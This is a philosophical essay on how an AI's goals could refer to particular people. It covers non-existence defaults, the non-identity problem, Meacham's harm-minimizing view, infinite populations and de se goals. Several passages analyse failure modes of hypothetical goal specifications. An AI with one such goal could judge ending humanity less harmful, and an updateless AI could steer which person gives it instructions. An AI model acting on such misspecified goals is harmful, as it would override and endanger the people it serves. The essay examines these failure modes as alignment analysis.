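Neutral free logic has difficulty with goals about several people. Under one set of rules, a compound sentence has no ordinary truth value if any part lacks one, so "if Alice suffers, Bob is safe" has none in w3, where Alice does not exist, even if Bob is safe. Under another set, the sentence is true if Bob is safe. A developer who adds up scores for Alice and Bob has the same choice when Alice does not exist, and can either leave the total undefined or count only Bob's score.

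### Putting a number on absence

Suppose an updateless agent chooses a policy that covers the years before Alice's birth. One policy leads to w2 for certain, where Alice has a wellbeing of 3. The other leads with equal probability to w1, where she has 8, or to w3. If the goal gives w3 a default score *d*, the second policy is worth

½ × 8 + ½ × *d* = 4 + *d*/2

This is greater than 3 exactly when *d* is greater than −2. The worst possible life scores 0, so the agent would refuse the gamble only if the default score for never existing were well below that of the worst possible life.

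| Rule for w3 | Value of the gamble | Against a sure w2 (3) | Against a sure w1 (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it undefined | None | No verdict | No verdict |
| Default of −4 | 2 | Worse | Worse |
| Default of 0 | 4 | Better | Worse |
| Default of 5 | 6.5 | Better | Worse |
| Fall back on "the user" (Carol, 10) | 9 | Better | Better |
| Leave w3 out and average the rest | 8 | Better | Equal |

Leaving w3 undefined avoids inventing a value for it, but a policy with even a one-in-a-million chance of w3 would then have no expected value, and an AI would need some other way to choose. A less drastic approach borrows the method of supervaluation from free logic, which counts a sentence as true if it is true on every way of filling the gaps. An AI could similarly rank one policy above another only if it does better on every acceptable default value *d* for w3. If any *d* from 0 to 10 is acceptable,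 the gamble is worth between 4 and 9, so it beats w2 without anyone having to choose a default. The gamble and a sure w1 have no settled ranking, because which is better depends on *d*.

A default can make an AI seek Alice's non-existence or avoid it. Suppose a policy moves a probability *p* from a scenario where she has wellbeing *a* to one where she never exists. The expected score changes by

*p*(*d* − *a*)

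With a default of 0, the AI would prefer Alice to exist unless her life were the worst possible, so it would choose a life of misery with a wellbeing of 1 over her never existing. With a default of 10, it would prefer her never to exist unless her life were perfect. With a default of 5, it would choose w3 over w2. The AI is indifferent to whether Alice exists only when *a* equals *d*, so no single default makes it indifferent in every case.

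The default doesn't matter if the AI can't affect the probability of w3. If that probability is *q* whatever the AI does, every policy gets the same *qd* added to its value, and the ranking stays the same. This is true for an assistant that plans from the present, because Alice has already been born and the assistant can't change that. (The default doesn't apply if she dies, since she will have had a life.) The choice of default therefore matters mainly for updateless agents and for systems whose decisions affect who comes into existence.

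Using a description instead avoids choosing a default, but it makes the goal about somebody else. In w3 the user is Carol, so the gamble scores 9, and the agent would prefer an even chance that Alice never exists to a guarantee of w1.

Leaving w3 out of the average gives the agent a reason to prevent exactly those lives of Alice's that would go worse than average. For example, a policy with equal chances of w1 and w2 is worth 5.5. If the agent could prevent Alice from existing in the histories that would have led to w2, only w1 would remain in the average and the score would rise to 8. This problem disappears if the agent's choices can't affect whether Alice exists, but then any fixed default would work too.

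One could instead refuse to rank w3 against scenarios that contain Alice. An argument from the philosopher John Broome shows that w3 would then have to be incomparable with both w1 and w2, rather than equally good. If w3 were exactly as good as both, then w1 and w2 would be equally good, although Alice has 8 in one and 3 in the other. A utility function can't express incomparability, because it assigns each scenario a number and any two numbers can be compared.

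### Can existing be better for someone than never existing?

A developer might hope that ethics would settle the default. If it is better for Alice to have a good life than never to have existed, then w3 should score lower than w1. Broome argues that this comparison never makes sense:

1. If living is better for Alice than never having lived, then if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her.
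2. But if she had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for".
3. So living can't be better for Alice than never having lived.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2012), in *Better to be than not to be?*, reject the first step of Broome's argument. They deny that "is worse for her" implies "would have been worse for her" when the person would not have existed. They treat "better for" as a relation among a person and two states of affairs, which can hold only if all three exist. Alice exists, and so do both states of affairs, because states of affairs are abstract and exist even when they don't obtain. It can therefore be true that never existing is worse for her than her actual life. If she had never existed, this would not have been true, because the relation would have had no person in it.

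This has a drawback, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admit. The philosopher Johan Brännmark pointed out to them that claims about what is true are normally connected to claims about what would be true. For example, someone who says that a medicine lowers her blood pressure implies something about what would happen if she stopped taking it. They reply that the connection still holds whenever the person exists in both outcomes. *Glad to be alive* (2023) also defends comparisons between a person's existence and her never having existed, provided that she does exist.

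Another way to defend comparisons between existence and nonexistence is to say that people who don't exist have a wellbeing of zero. Melinda Roberts argues that someone with no properties has nothing that adds to or subtracts from her wellbeing, so the total is zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this nonsensical, because having zero wellbeing is itself a property, and only someone who exists can have it. They suggest asking what Alice's guardian angel would choose for her sake. The angel would presumably bring her into existence if her life would be good and not if it would be wretched, and we can work this out without assigning a wellbeing level to the absent Alice.

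A developer can use the guardian angel to set *d* in a principled way. It should equal the score of a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. If that score is 5, w3 gets a 5, which determines its place in the ranking but doesn't measure how Alice fares there.

Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert object to the assumption, shared by Broome and his critics, that an outcome can be better for someone only if that person exists. They imagine Connie, who doesn't actually exist but would have a wellbeing of 20 in outcome A and 10 in outcome B. Surely A is better for Connie than B, but on this assumption that isn't actually true, since there is no Connie. If such comparisons also shouldn't depend on which outcome is actual, then no outcome is ever better for anybody who might not have existed, which is absurd.

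Arrhenius and Rabinowicz can answer that the comparisons do change, since A would be better for Connie if she existed. Greaves and Cusbert prefer to drop the assumption. They suggest that "A is better for Connie than B" compares two lives, or ways things could go for her, and that lives can stand in this relation whether or not anyone leads them. They conclude only that metaphysics doesn't rule out that existing can be better than never existing. Theron Pummer's *The Worseness of Nonexistence* nevertheless lists them, based on work from 2016, among those who accept the comparison.

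Comparing lives suits an updateless agent better, because such an agent needs scores that stay the same whichever history turns out to be actual. If w3 were worse for Alice only when judged from histories that contain her, the agent would have to decide which history to judge from before it could choose a policy.

### Ghosts and the pointers problem

The person a goal is about may also be missing from the actual world. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help make her pen friend Daniel happy, but fraudsters invented Daniel. His wellbeing is then undefined in every scenario the assistant can bring about. If all these scenarios get the same default score, the assistant has no reason to choose one action over another. If the goal falls back on "whoever writes Daniel's letters", the assistant will try to make the fraudsters happy.

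The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about how things are, not just how they seem. Wentworth might want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if he never finds out. But people's values concern things in their own picture of the world, some of which may not exist. If Wentworth values the happiness of ghosts, he wants ghosts to actually be happy, and it is unclear what an AI should do about that if there are no ghosts.

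He makes this precise with an idealised person who has a causal model of the world and chooses actions to maximise expected utility. Most variables in the model, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, are *latent*, meaning that the person infers them from what they see and hear. The person's utility is a function of these latent variables. An AI will have a different and probably better model. The pointers problem is to find which features of the world or of the AI's model, if any, correspond to the person's latent variables, and to explain what "correspond" means.

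An AI that plans with the person's model of the world may make wrong predictions, but the things the person values may not appear in the AI's own model. Asking the person to rate outcomes doesn't solve this problem, because ratings reflect only what the person notices. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. If he ranks a world low because he sees mass graves in a news report, the AI learns to prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

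Some latent variables surely correspond to something in the world. Wentworth points out that an alien with a very different model could still notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tree tells you about others. This is encouraging for "tree" and perhaps for "person", but it helps less with "Alice", because what matters about her isn't a pattern that recurs elsewhere.

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the problem's name, replied that nobody should impose a solution, because how to handle a failed correspondence depends on what the person wants. He argued that an ideally rational person would want the AI to use their beliefs as well as their utility function. If an AI believed the moon was made of blue cheese and the person didn't trust that belief, the person couldn't trust its plans, even if it had their values exactly right. If the person does trust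 how the AI learns about the world, an AI that started from the person's beliefs would come to trust that method too, so nothing would be lost.

One objection is that real people's beliefs are full of errors. Demski answers that the AI should use the starting beliefs people would endorse on reflection, rather than the ones they currently hold. People often discover that something they cared about isn't real, and they have views about how to respond, so an AI should learn which responses they endorse. For example, Alice might want the assistant to tell her that Daniel isn't real and then help her find a real friend.

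Wentworth agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle the failures, but he still expects a general method for finding correspondences that reports an error when it finds none instead of returning a wrong answer. The two positions are fairly compatible, because a system needs to detect that "Daniel" refers to nobody before it can ask what Alice would want done about it.

Demski's approach also suggests setting the default for w3 by asking Alice. If she would rather have the life she has in w2 than never have existed, her *d* is below 3. If she would also prefer an even chance of w1 or w3 to a sure w2, it is above −2. Most people have never considered such questions and might answer differently on another day, but even this rough range is enough to decide some choices. On any default between −2 and 3, the gamble is worth between 3 and 5.5, so an agent acting for Alice should never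 give up a sure w1 for it.

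## Who counts as better or worse off when a choice changes who is born?

An assistant can ask Alice whether she would rather have a mediocre life than never have existed, but it can't ask a person whose existence depends on the choice. Such choices also often determine which of two people will exist, as when Alice's parents had Carol instead of her in w3. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that concern for particular individuals gives little guidance in such cases. This puzzle is known as the non-identity problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* still describes it as among the hardest in population ethics.

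### A child now or a different child later

Parfit's example is a 14-year-old girl who has a child at once instead of waiting until she could look after one properly. Johansson (2018), in *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases*, uses a similar case. Wilma's child will have an incurable disease if she conceives now, but she can have a healthy child instead if she first takes a pill every day for two months. She finds the pills inconvenient, so she conceives now and has Will instead of the healthy child, Liam. Will and Liam would come from different eggs and sperm, so on the usual view of origins they are two people.

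Suppose Will has a wellbeing of 5 and Liam would have had 10. In this section, a life at zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding, so Will's life is hard but worth living.

| | Wilma | Will | Liam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceive now | 10 | 5 | Never exists |
| Wait | 10 | Never exists | 10 |

Most people think Wilma should have waited. But a goal that follows individuals de re finds nobody who is worse off because she didn't. Wilma has 10 either way, Will would not otherwise have existed, and there is no Liam to complain. Johansson takes the resulting argument from the philosopher David Boonin:

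1. Wilma's action makes nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. If so, it harms nobody.
3. If it harms nobody, it wrongs nobody.
4. If it wrongs nobody, it is permissible.

Boonin accepts that Wilma did nothing wrong, but the same reasoning is harder to accept on a larger scale. Parfit imagines a society that uses up a natural resource. People live slightly better for a few centuries, and their successors live much worse for many centuries after that. The policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two nobody alive would have been born if the society had conserved the resource. An AI that advised the government and cared only about making particular people better off would find nobody the policy had harmed.

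One solution is to add up everyone's wellbeing regardless of who they are. Waiting is then better, with a total of 20 rather than 15. But an AI with the goal of maximizing this total would have a reason to create happy people whenever it could, and it would prefer 1,001 people with a wellbeing of 1 to ten people with a wellbeing of 100. Parfit called a result of this kind the Repugnant Conclusion. Johansson suspects that either Boonin or the defenders of such an impersonal approach are right, but many philosophers have looked for a third answer.

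One view is that Wilma harms Will after all. Molly Gardner proposes, roughly, that a condition harms someone if they would be better off in that respect had they existed without it. Will would be healthier if he existed without his disease, so Wilma harms him by causing it. Johansson replies with the case of a surgeon who gives a blind man normal sight. After every operation, her assistant does further work, which occasionally, by chance, improves the patient's sight even more. We can suppose that if the man had not ended up with normal sight, he would have had better than normal sight. Gardner's account then implies that the surgeon harmed him by curing his blindness.

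Johansson also points out that conceiving Will would seem permissible if Wilma's only alternative were to have no child, even though she would be doing the same thing to Will. So the objection to her choice must involve Liam, and an answer has to include him in the comparison.

### Whoever turns out to be her child

Caspar Hare brings him in through a role. In *Voices from Another World* (2007), he argues that what matters is sometimes how things would have gone for whoever would have occupied your place, including someone who never comes to exist. Waiting is better for Wilma's child de dicto, because whoever is her child fares better if she waits. With child(w) for the child Wilma has in outcome w, the two ways of scoring her options are:

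De dicto: the wellbeing in w of child(w), which is 5 now and 10 later

De re: the wellbeing in w of Will, which is 5 now and has no value later

This has the same structure as the user goal, with "Wilma's child" in place of "the user", but the de dicto reading seems less suspicious here. People who save for a child they have not yet conceived want the money to benefit whoever that child turns out to be, and they aren't confused about whom they care for.

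Still, this may not be what people mean when they criticise Wilma. Parfit observes that we instinctively object to the girl's decision because, if she had waited, she would probably have given *him*, her child, a better start in life. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham thinks this wording suggests a de re reading. He adds that if the objection is de dicto, it isn't a judgment about how the choice affects a person at all. Johansson notes that on Hare's approach no particular individual need be harmed. Someone who cares about roles only because particular people fill them may therefore ask why it matters that the role would have gone to somebody happier.

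A more practical difficulty arises once Will is born and fills the role of Wilma's child. Suppose the hospital could secretly exchange him for a healthier newborn. Wilma's child, de dicto, would go from 5 to 10, but nobody who loved Will would want the exchange. Hare claims only that the de dicto comparison *sometimes* matters, so he needn't approve of the exchange. An AI, however, would need a rule for when to stop following the role. It seems natural to follow the role until someone exists to fill it, and then to follow that person.

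### Pairing Will with Liam

Meacham's theory includes a rule of this kind. The theory combines a way of measuring harm with a way of deciding who counts as the same person in different outcomes.

A person's *peak* is the highest wellbeing they have in any outcome the agent could bring about, counting zero for outcomes in which they don't exist. The harm an option does is the total amount by which the people in its outcome fall short of their peaks:

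harm(W) = the sum, over everyone s who exists in W, of [peak(s) − the wellbeing of s in W]

On Meacham's Harm Minimizing View, an option is permissible if and only if no other option does less harm. Nonexistence counts as zero welfare only when finding a person's peak, the highest welfare they have under any available option. Someone who doesn't exist in an outcome adds nothing to its harm, however good their life would have been. Creating one person with welfare +5 and another with −5 therefore does 5 units of harm, all to the miserable person, while creating nobody does none. This matches the common intuition that we have a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones.

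If Will and Liam count as two people, the view fails to help. Will's peak is 5 and Liam's is 10, each child would be at his peak, and both options do zero harm. Meacham therefore identifies people across outcomes by what he calls a *saturating counterpart relation*. For a choice at time t, and for each ordered pair of available outcomes Wi and Wj, the relation must satisfy four conditions:

1. **One-to-one function.** It maps nobody in Wi to more than one person in Wj, and no two people in Wi to the same person.
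2. **Before-t match.** It maps everyone who exists before t in Wi to someone who exists before t in Wj and is exactly like them in all qualitative respects up to t.
3. **Saturation.** It maps as many people in Wi to people in Wj as possible.
4. **Minimization.** No other mapping that meets the first three conditions would give Wi a lower harm.

Wilma exists before the choice, so the before-t match pairs her with herself. That leaves one child in each outcome, and saturation pairs them. The child's peak is now 10 in both outcomes:

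harm(conceive now) = (10 − 10) + (10 − 5) = 5

harm(wait) = (10 − 10) + (10 − 10) = 0

So Wilma should wait, because otherwise her child would be worse off than his counterpart. The same pairing also deals with the choice between ten people at 100 and a huge population at 1. Ten members of the larger population have counterparts who are 99 units better off, so choosing the larger population does 990 units of harm, while choosing the smaller one does none.

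Meacham's relation can pair Will with Liam even if they don't resemble each other, which makes it very different from Lewis's. Meacham leaves open whether the relation also determines what is possible for Will or is only a device for moral comparison. Williams (2013), in *Possible Persons and the Problem of Prenatal Harm*, stays closer to Lewis by linking possible children through objective similarities, which she divides into biological, environmental and decisional ones.

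Meacham's approach is also awkward to express as a utility function, because the harm an option does depends on what else was available. If the only options are having no child and having a child with welfare 5, both are permissible. If the parent could also give that same child a life with welfare 10, then choosing the life at 5 does 5 units of harm and is no longer permissible, but having no child still is. No fixed scores for the three scenarios can produce both results. Melinda Roberts has suggested making the agent's options part of each scenario's description, but then two choices with different options can never have a scenario in common.

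Meacham regards this dependence as a strength. He defends it with Parfit's Mere-Addition Paradox, which compares three populations:

| Outcome | Population | Harm if all three are available |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Ten people at 10 | 0 |
| W2 | Ten people at 10 and ten more at 5 | 40 |
| W3 | Twenty people at 9 | 10 |

When people compare two outcomes at a time, they tend to find W1 and W2 both acceptable, W3 better than W2, and W1 better than W3. Meacham's view matches each of these judgments. He proves that anyone who accepts them all, and thinks that every choice includes at least one permissible option, must also accept that whether an option is permissible can depend on which other options are available.

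An updateless agent faces a further problem. The before-t match stops an assistant today from treating Bob as Alice's counterpart, because Alice already exists. But an updateless agent chooses its policy as if from the very beginning, when nobody exists, so the condition protects no one. Suppose the agent must choose between w1, where Alice has 8 on the original scale, and w3, where Carol has 10, and everyone else fares the same in both. Saturation and minimization leave a shortfall of 2 in w1 and none in w3. The agent ought therefore to choose w3, where Alice never exists, because her counterpart Carol does better there.

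### Futures with nobody in them

Suppose an agent can bring about one of three futures, and that nobody who would live in them exists yet.

| Future | Wellbeing | Peaks | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Equal | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Empty | Nobody | None | 0 |

The person with 1 in the unequal future has a counterpart with 2 in the equal future, and one of the three people in the equal future has a counterpart with 3 in the unequal future. Only the empty future contains no harm, so on Meacham's view it is the only permissible choice, even though everyone in the other two would have a life worth living. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, uses "antinatalism" for the position that human extinction is better than survival even if the additional people would be happy. Meacham's view gives the antinatalist's answer when all three futures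 are available, but not when the choice is between the empty future and one of the others.

This result does not depend on the unusual pairing, because ordinary identity produces the same harms if the same three people would exist in both populated futures. Comparing only people who already exist when the agent chooses would avoid the result by making all three futures permissible. But it would also permit parents to give a child a life barely worth living when they could have given the same child a wonderful one without making anyone else worse off. Few people who care about how individuals fare would accept this.

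Meacham discusses a two-person version, in which wellbeing is (5, 10) in one populated future and (6, 9) in the other. Each does 1 unit of harm, and again only the empty future does none. He suggests that this result seems wrong because we reason from simpler choices. Either populated future would be permissible if the only alternative were the empty one, and we wrongly assume that it stays permissible when all three are available. This is consistent with what he says about the Mere-Addition Paradox, but it should do little to reassure anyone who wants to give an AI this goal, because a planner usually has many options. A populated future does no harm only if nobody in it has a better-off counterpart in any other available future, as would be true if (3, 3, 3) were available. When resources are limited and there are many ways to share them, some people will nearly always have better-off counterparts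 in another available future.

Critics had already raised a related worry. If humanity continues, most future people may be happy, but some will have lives not worth living, and on Meacham's view only those miserable lives count when we compare survival with an empty future. He replies that intuitions about extinction also reflect other considerations, such as a right to have children and the value of the species' survival. He also suggests measuring harm by a person's *expected* wellbeing. If a child has a 90% chance of 8 and a 10% chance of −2, her expected wellbeing is 7, so having her does no harm. Averaging the harms instead gives an expected harm of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which makes having her impermissible if the alternative is to have no child.

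Whether harm is measured by actual or expected wellbeing could decide whether an AI with this goal would end humanity. Suppose that doing so would deprive eight billion living people of 20 units of wellbeing each, for a total loss of 160 billion. If humanity survives, 200 billion of the people born later will have a wellbeing of −1, and many trillions will flourish. If the AI counts actual wellbeing, the good lives don't offset the bad ones. Survival then does 200 billion units of harm, which is more than extinction does. If the AI counts expected wellbeing, and every future person's is positive, survival does no harm. But the AI can calculate a future person's expected wellbeing only if it can determine who counts as the same person across possible outcomes, so it still faces the problem of identifying people.

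### Do essences matter to Wilma's choice?

The non-identity problem seems to depend on the assumption that Will could not have come from a different egg and sperm. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta has challenged this reliance on essences. Lewis gives one reason to doubt the assumption. Meacham quotes him as saying that philosophers who preach that origins are essential are right "in the context of their own preaching". In a conversation about giving one's child a good start, the two children may be counterparts, and it is then true that the child could have had a better life. Meacham thinks it would be uncomfortable if whether it is permissible to have a child depended on the conversation, so he prefers to fix the counterpart relation for all moral judgments.

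Defenders of the problem can reply that they need less than Dasgupta's challenge may suggest. Johansson allows that the egg and sperm that produced Will might conceivably have met two months later, but the problem requires only that they *would* not have. Defenders still need the difference between the two eggs to matter morally, which seems doubtful. Suppose a doctor told Wilma that, because of an oddity of her body, waiting would produce a child from the very same egg and sperm. It would be strange if this fact turned an innocent choice into a wrong one. Parfit himself held the No Difference View. On this view, if we believe that the same people will exist whatever we do and then discover that different people will, our moral deliberations should not change.

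Johansson examines a proposal on which Wilma's choice has a victim even though the two children are different people. Suppose Williamson's necessitism is true, so that Liam exists even though Wilma never conceives him. Like Alice in w3, he has no wellbeing, so Wilma can't have made him worse off. But there may also be a compound object, William, whose parts are Will and Liam. William has Will's brain and so presumably Will's experiences, which gives him a wellbeing of 5. If Wilma had waited, he would have had Liam's brain and a wellbeing of 10. So Wilma made a particular individual worse off, and the first premise of the argument for her innocence is false.

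Johansson doesn't endorse this proposal, because he doesn't believe that merely possible people exist. He thinks those who do should take it seriously, and he considers what else they would have to accept. If William exists, so does a compound of Will, Liam and every other child Wilma could have had, along with countless others, and Wilma harms them all. For anyone with a modest wellbeing of, say, 5, there is also a compound of that person and some merely possible person who would have had 8. Creating the second person would presumably raise the compound's wellbeing to 13, so failing to create happy people harms someone. This implication made impersonal theories unattractive, though Johansson thinks it is easier to accept when a living individual loses out.

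The compound of Will and Liam adds little for someone writing a goal, because they would have to decide which compounds to count, and counting this one amounts to choosing to compare Will with Liam. Meacham's conditions at least provide a definite procedure for making that choice.

### Pairings in infinite populations

Meacham restricts his theory to finite populations. For two populations of the same finite size, a one-to-one pairing of their members can show that one population is better, even if no one belongs to both. If everyone in the first is at least as well off as their partner in the second, and at least one person is better off than their partner, the first has more total wellbeing.

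This reasoning fails for infinite populations. In *Infinite Utility*, Jonsson (2021) compares a future in which every generation has a billion people at wellbeing level 2 with one in which every generation has ten people at level 2.1. Both futures contain infinitely many people, so we can pair them one-to-one, and everyone in the second future is then better off than their partner in the first. Yet it is hard to believe, at least for someone who cares about total wellbeing, that the second future is better.

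A pairing can even make a population better than itself. Suppose one person lives in each period, and wellbeing alternates forever:

1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, ...

We can match the person in period 1 to the person in period 2, everyone in a later odd period to the person two periods earlier, and everyone in an even period to the person two periods later. Everyone then has exactly one partner, nobody's partner is worse off than they are, and the first person's partner is better off by 1. The matching therefore suggests an improvement, even though it compares the sequence with itself.

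Meacham's minimization condition would block that pairing, since it selects the pairing with the least harm, but it creates the opposite problem. One endless future might have 99 good lives in every 100, and another only one. Both would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. If none of these people exist yet, we can pair good lives with good ones and bad with bad, with nobody left over. Choosing either future then harms no one, so both are permissible.

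Following people by strict identity doesn't help either, as Jonsson shows with an endless version of Parfit's resource case:

Conserve: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, ...

Deplete: 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, ...

The two futures have no people in common, and the principles for comparing infinite worlds person by person can't rank these futures. Even if we count people who don't exist as having zero welfare, infinitely many people do better under conservation and infinitely many do better under depletion.

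Jonsson's solution is to compare what he calls *people at times*. He reads "the person born at time t" de dicto, so it refers to whoever is born at t in each future, and he treats these people as counterparts. He derives this pairing from the No Difference View. From the third period onwards, the person born at each time has a wellbeing of 2 under conservation and 1 under depletion, so conservation is better. Because birth times are ordered, Jonsson can also use principles that add up wellbeing in that order, which would favour the future with 99 good lives in every 100. His model assumes that one person is born in each period, at the same times in every future. He acknowledges that cases in which people are born a second earlier, or two at a time, need a more flexible relation.

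This approach can conflict with what is better for particular people. In an example Jonsson takes from Amanda Askell, a freezer contains infinitely many embryos, and someone can incubate them in any order, one per period. The living conditions alternate between 1 and 2 as before. A different order can move the first embryo from a bad period to a good one without making anybody else worse off. The new order is better if we compare person by person, but no different if we compare by birth time, because each period still contains one person with the same wellbeing.

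Jonsson thinks it plausible that the order shouldn't matter, and he may be right for a goal about humanity in general. But if the first embryo is Alice, the new order raises her wellbeing from 1 to 2, so a goal about her has to favour it.

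## How can a goal refer to the one who holds it, and can a machine copy such a goal?

Alice wants *her* life to go well, and she would still want this if she forgot her name. She probably doesn't think of her goal as "Alice's wellbeing". Philosophers call an attitude *de se* (Latin for "about oneself") when someone holds it about herself as herself, as she would express with "I" or "me". Many human goals are de se, so a machine that learns its goals from people needs a way to handle the "me" in them.

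### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Then Perry realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his cart.

John Perry stopped because he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi" has the same problem, and it may not even fit him. He could have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different store, and still have been right that he was making a mess.

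A de re belief is not enough either. Suppose Perry had seen himself in a mirror at the end of the aisle without recognising himself. He could have pointed and said, "He is making a mess." He would then have believed of John Perry that he was making a mess, but he would have walked faster to catch the man in the mirror.

Goals work the same way. Suppose a delivery robot has the goal that robot 7 never runs out of power. It is robot 7, but nothing in its software connects that label with its own battery. It might use the last of its charge driving around the warehouse looking for robot 7.

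Perry solves this by distinguishing the state a believer is in from what the believer believes. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, which leads each of them to check their own cart. But they believe different things, because each belief is about a different person. Some philosophers think that "I" raises no special problem and that such cases are like Ralph's failure to realise that the man in the brown hat is Ortcutt. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he originally meant. Whichever view is right, robot 7 needs some link between its label and its own controls.

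### Marking someone in a scenario

Even a complete description of a scenario doesn't include the information that one of the people in it is me. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, illustrates this with two gods who know exactly which possible world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, although there are no more facts about their world to learn. Each god can also want exactly this world to be actual without caring which god he is. If he did want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more, but he wouldn't want the world to be any different.

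Someone who accepts bare identities might say that the gods do lack a fact about their world. There could be a second world with all the same qualities in which the gods had traded places, and perhaps they don't know which of the two worlds is theirs. Lewis replies that we can suppose they know this too, and each god may still wonder which of the two mountains in their world he is on.

Lewis therefore represents de se attitudes with *centred worlds*, each of which is a scenario together with a marked individual and, usually, a time. He credits a similar idea to Quine, who imagined a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. Some scenarios contain one such cat on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, so the cat neither simply wants nor simply fears those scenarios. It wants centred worlds in which the marked cat is on the roof.

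If we leave out the time, a selfish goal depends on both a scenario w and a marked individual x:

Selfish goal: S(w, x) = the wellbeing in w of x

The user goal and the Alice goal give each scenario at most one score, but S can give the same scenario several scores. In w4, which contains two copies of Alice, S is 7 if we mark one copy and 2 if we mark the other.

Lewis thinks decision theory otherwise changes very little, except that probabilities and utilities apply to centred worlds instead of worlds. In his example, an amnesiac called Lingens is lost in a library. He knows that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is at Stanford, where the way out is down, and the other is in Harvard's Widener Library, where the way out is up. Suppose he is also certain that both will go down. He then knows what will happen in the world, but not whether he will get out. His probability of escaping equals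 his probability of being the Stanford amnesiac.

Ninan (2012), in *Counterfactual attitudes and multi-centered worlds*, explains why we can't represent Lingens's beliefs using only scenarios that contain Lingens himself, with no separate mark. Suppose that Lingens could not have existed without coming from a sperm and an egg. Then he came from them in every scenario that contains him, so merely by believing that he has a moustache, he would also believe that he came from a sperm and an egg. But he could know that he has a moustache and still think that the theory of sperm and eggs is nonsense. A centred world avoids this problem because the marked person can be anyone, including someone with a different origin.

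### Imagining that you had never met

Lewis explains attitudes about other people in terms of attitudes about oneself. In Ninan's version of Quine's story, Ralph sees Ortcutt sneaking around the waterfront. Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy because Ortcutt is the man Ralph sees there, and because Ralph believes "the man I see there is a spy". Seeing Ortcutt connects Ralph to him much as Kaplan's causal link does, except that for Lewis the link is usually part of what Ralph believes.

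Ninan argues that Lewis's account fails for imagining, wishing and dreaming. Suppose that seeing Ortcutt on the waterfront is Ralph's only connection with him. Ralph can still look at Ortcutt and imagine never having seen him there. On Lewis's account, Ralph would have to imagine a scenario in which he doesn't see the man he sees on the waterfront, and there is no such scenario. And if Ralph imagines seeing someone or other dump a body on the waterfront, with nobody in particular in mind, the account wrongly implies that he imagines this of Ortcutt.

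An AI's goal can have the same fault if it identifies Alice as "the person who gave me this instruction". On Lewis's pattern, the AI scores each scenario by the wellbeing of whoever gave the marked AI the instruction there. It can't work out whether Alice would have been better off if she had never used the AI, because nobody gave the instruction in that scenario. If Bob gives the instruction in another scenario, the AI scores Bob's wellbeing there. An updateless AI might even prefer policies that lead somebody easy to please to give the instruction instead of Alice.

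The obvious repair is to say "the person who *actually* gave me this instruction", which refers to Alice in every scenario, as user(@) does. Ninan objects that Ralph may know Ortcutt in two ways and imagine that the man on the waterfront and Bernard Ortcutt are two different men. If both descriptions included "actually", Ralph would be imagining that Ortcutt is distinct from Ortcutt. A bank's AI faces this problem if Alice is both the holder of account 12 and a suspicious caller, but the AI doesn't know whether they are the same person. It has to plan for the possibility that they are two people.

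Some of Ralph's thoughts seem clear but would count as incoherent even if we gave each thought two contents, one with "actually" and one without, and required only one of them to be possible. For example, Ralph could imagine that the two men are distinct, that he never saw the first, and that the second never went by the name "Bernard Ortcutt". Neither content of this thought is possible.

Ninan's solution is to mark other people as well as oneself. A multi-centred world for Ralph might be

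(w′, t′, {(Ralph, x′), (Ortcutt, y′)})

where w′ is a scenario, t′ is a time in it, x′ stands for Ralph and y′ stands for Ortcutt. Ralph can imagine never having seen Ortcutt because x′ need not see y′. If Ralph knows Ortcutt in two ways, Ninan attaches a label for each way, so the man on the waterfront and the man called Bernard Ortcutt can be two people in the imagined scenario.

For the AI's goal, we can mark y′ as Alice and score the scenario by the wellbeing of y′, whether or not y′ ever gave an instruction. The AI uses the instruction only to identify whom to mark. If Alice doesn't exist in the scenario, Ninan suggests marking a special "null" individual or someone who doesn't exist there. This records her absence but doesn't give the scenario a score.

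Ninan's framework allows any individual to represent Alice. This is right for imagination, because Ralph can decide whom he is imagining things about. But a goal needs a rule for choosing whom to mark. Without one, an AI could raise its score by marking the happiest person in each scenario. When the AI plans from the present, it can mark the woman who gave the instruction and track her through each possible future. For scenarios with a different past, it needs a criterion of identity or resemblance, and philosophers disagree about those criteria.

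### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asks what a selfish agent would look like if someone had to design it. Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, describes three designs and finds a difficulty with each:

- **It cares about its own perceptions.** An example is AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run in full. The agent cares about itself because the perceptions it tries to improve are its own, but it would want to change its own goal in some situations.
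- **It has a fixed goal that contains a detailed description of itself.** This goal can stay the same whatever the agent learns. But human selfishness can't have started this way, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.
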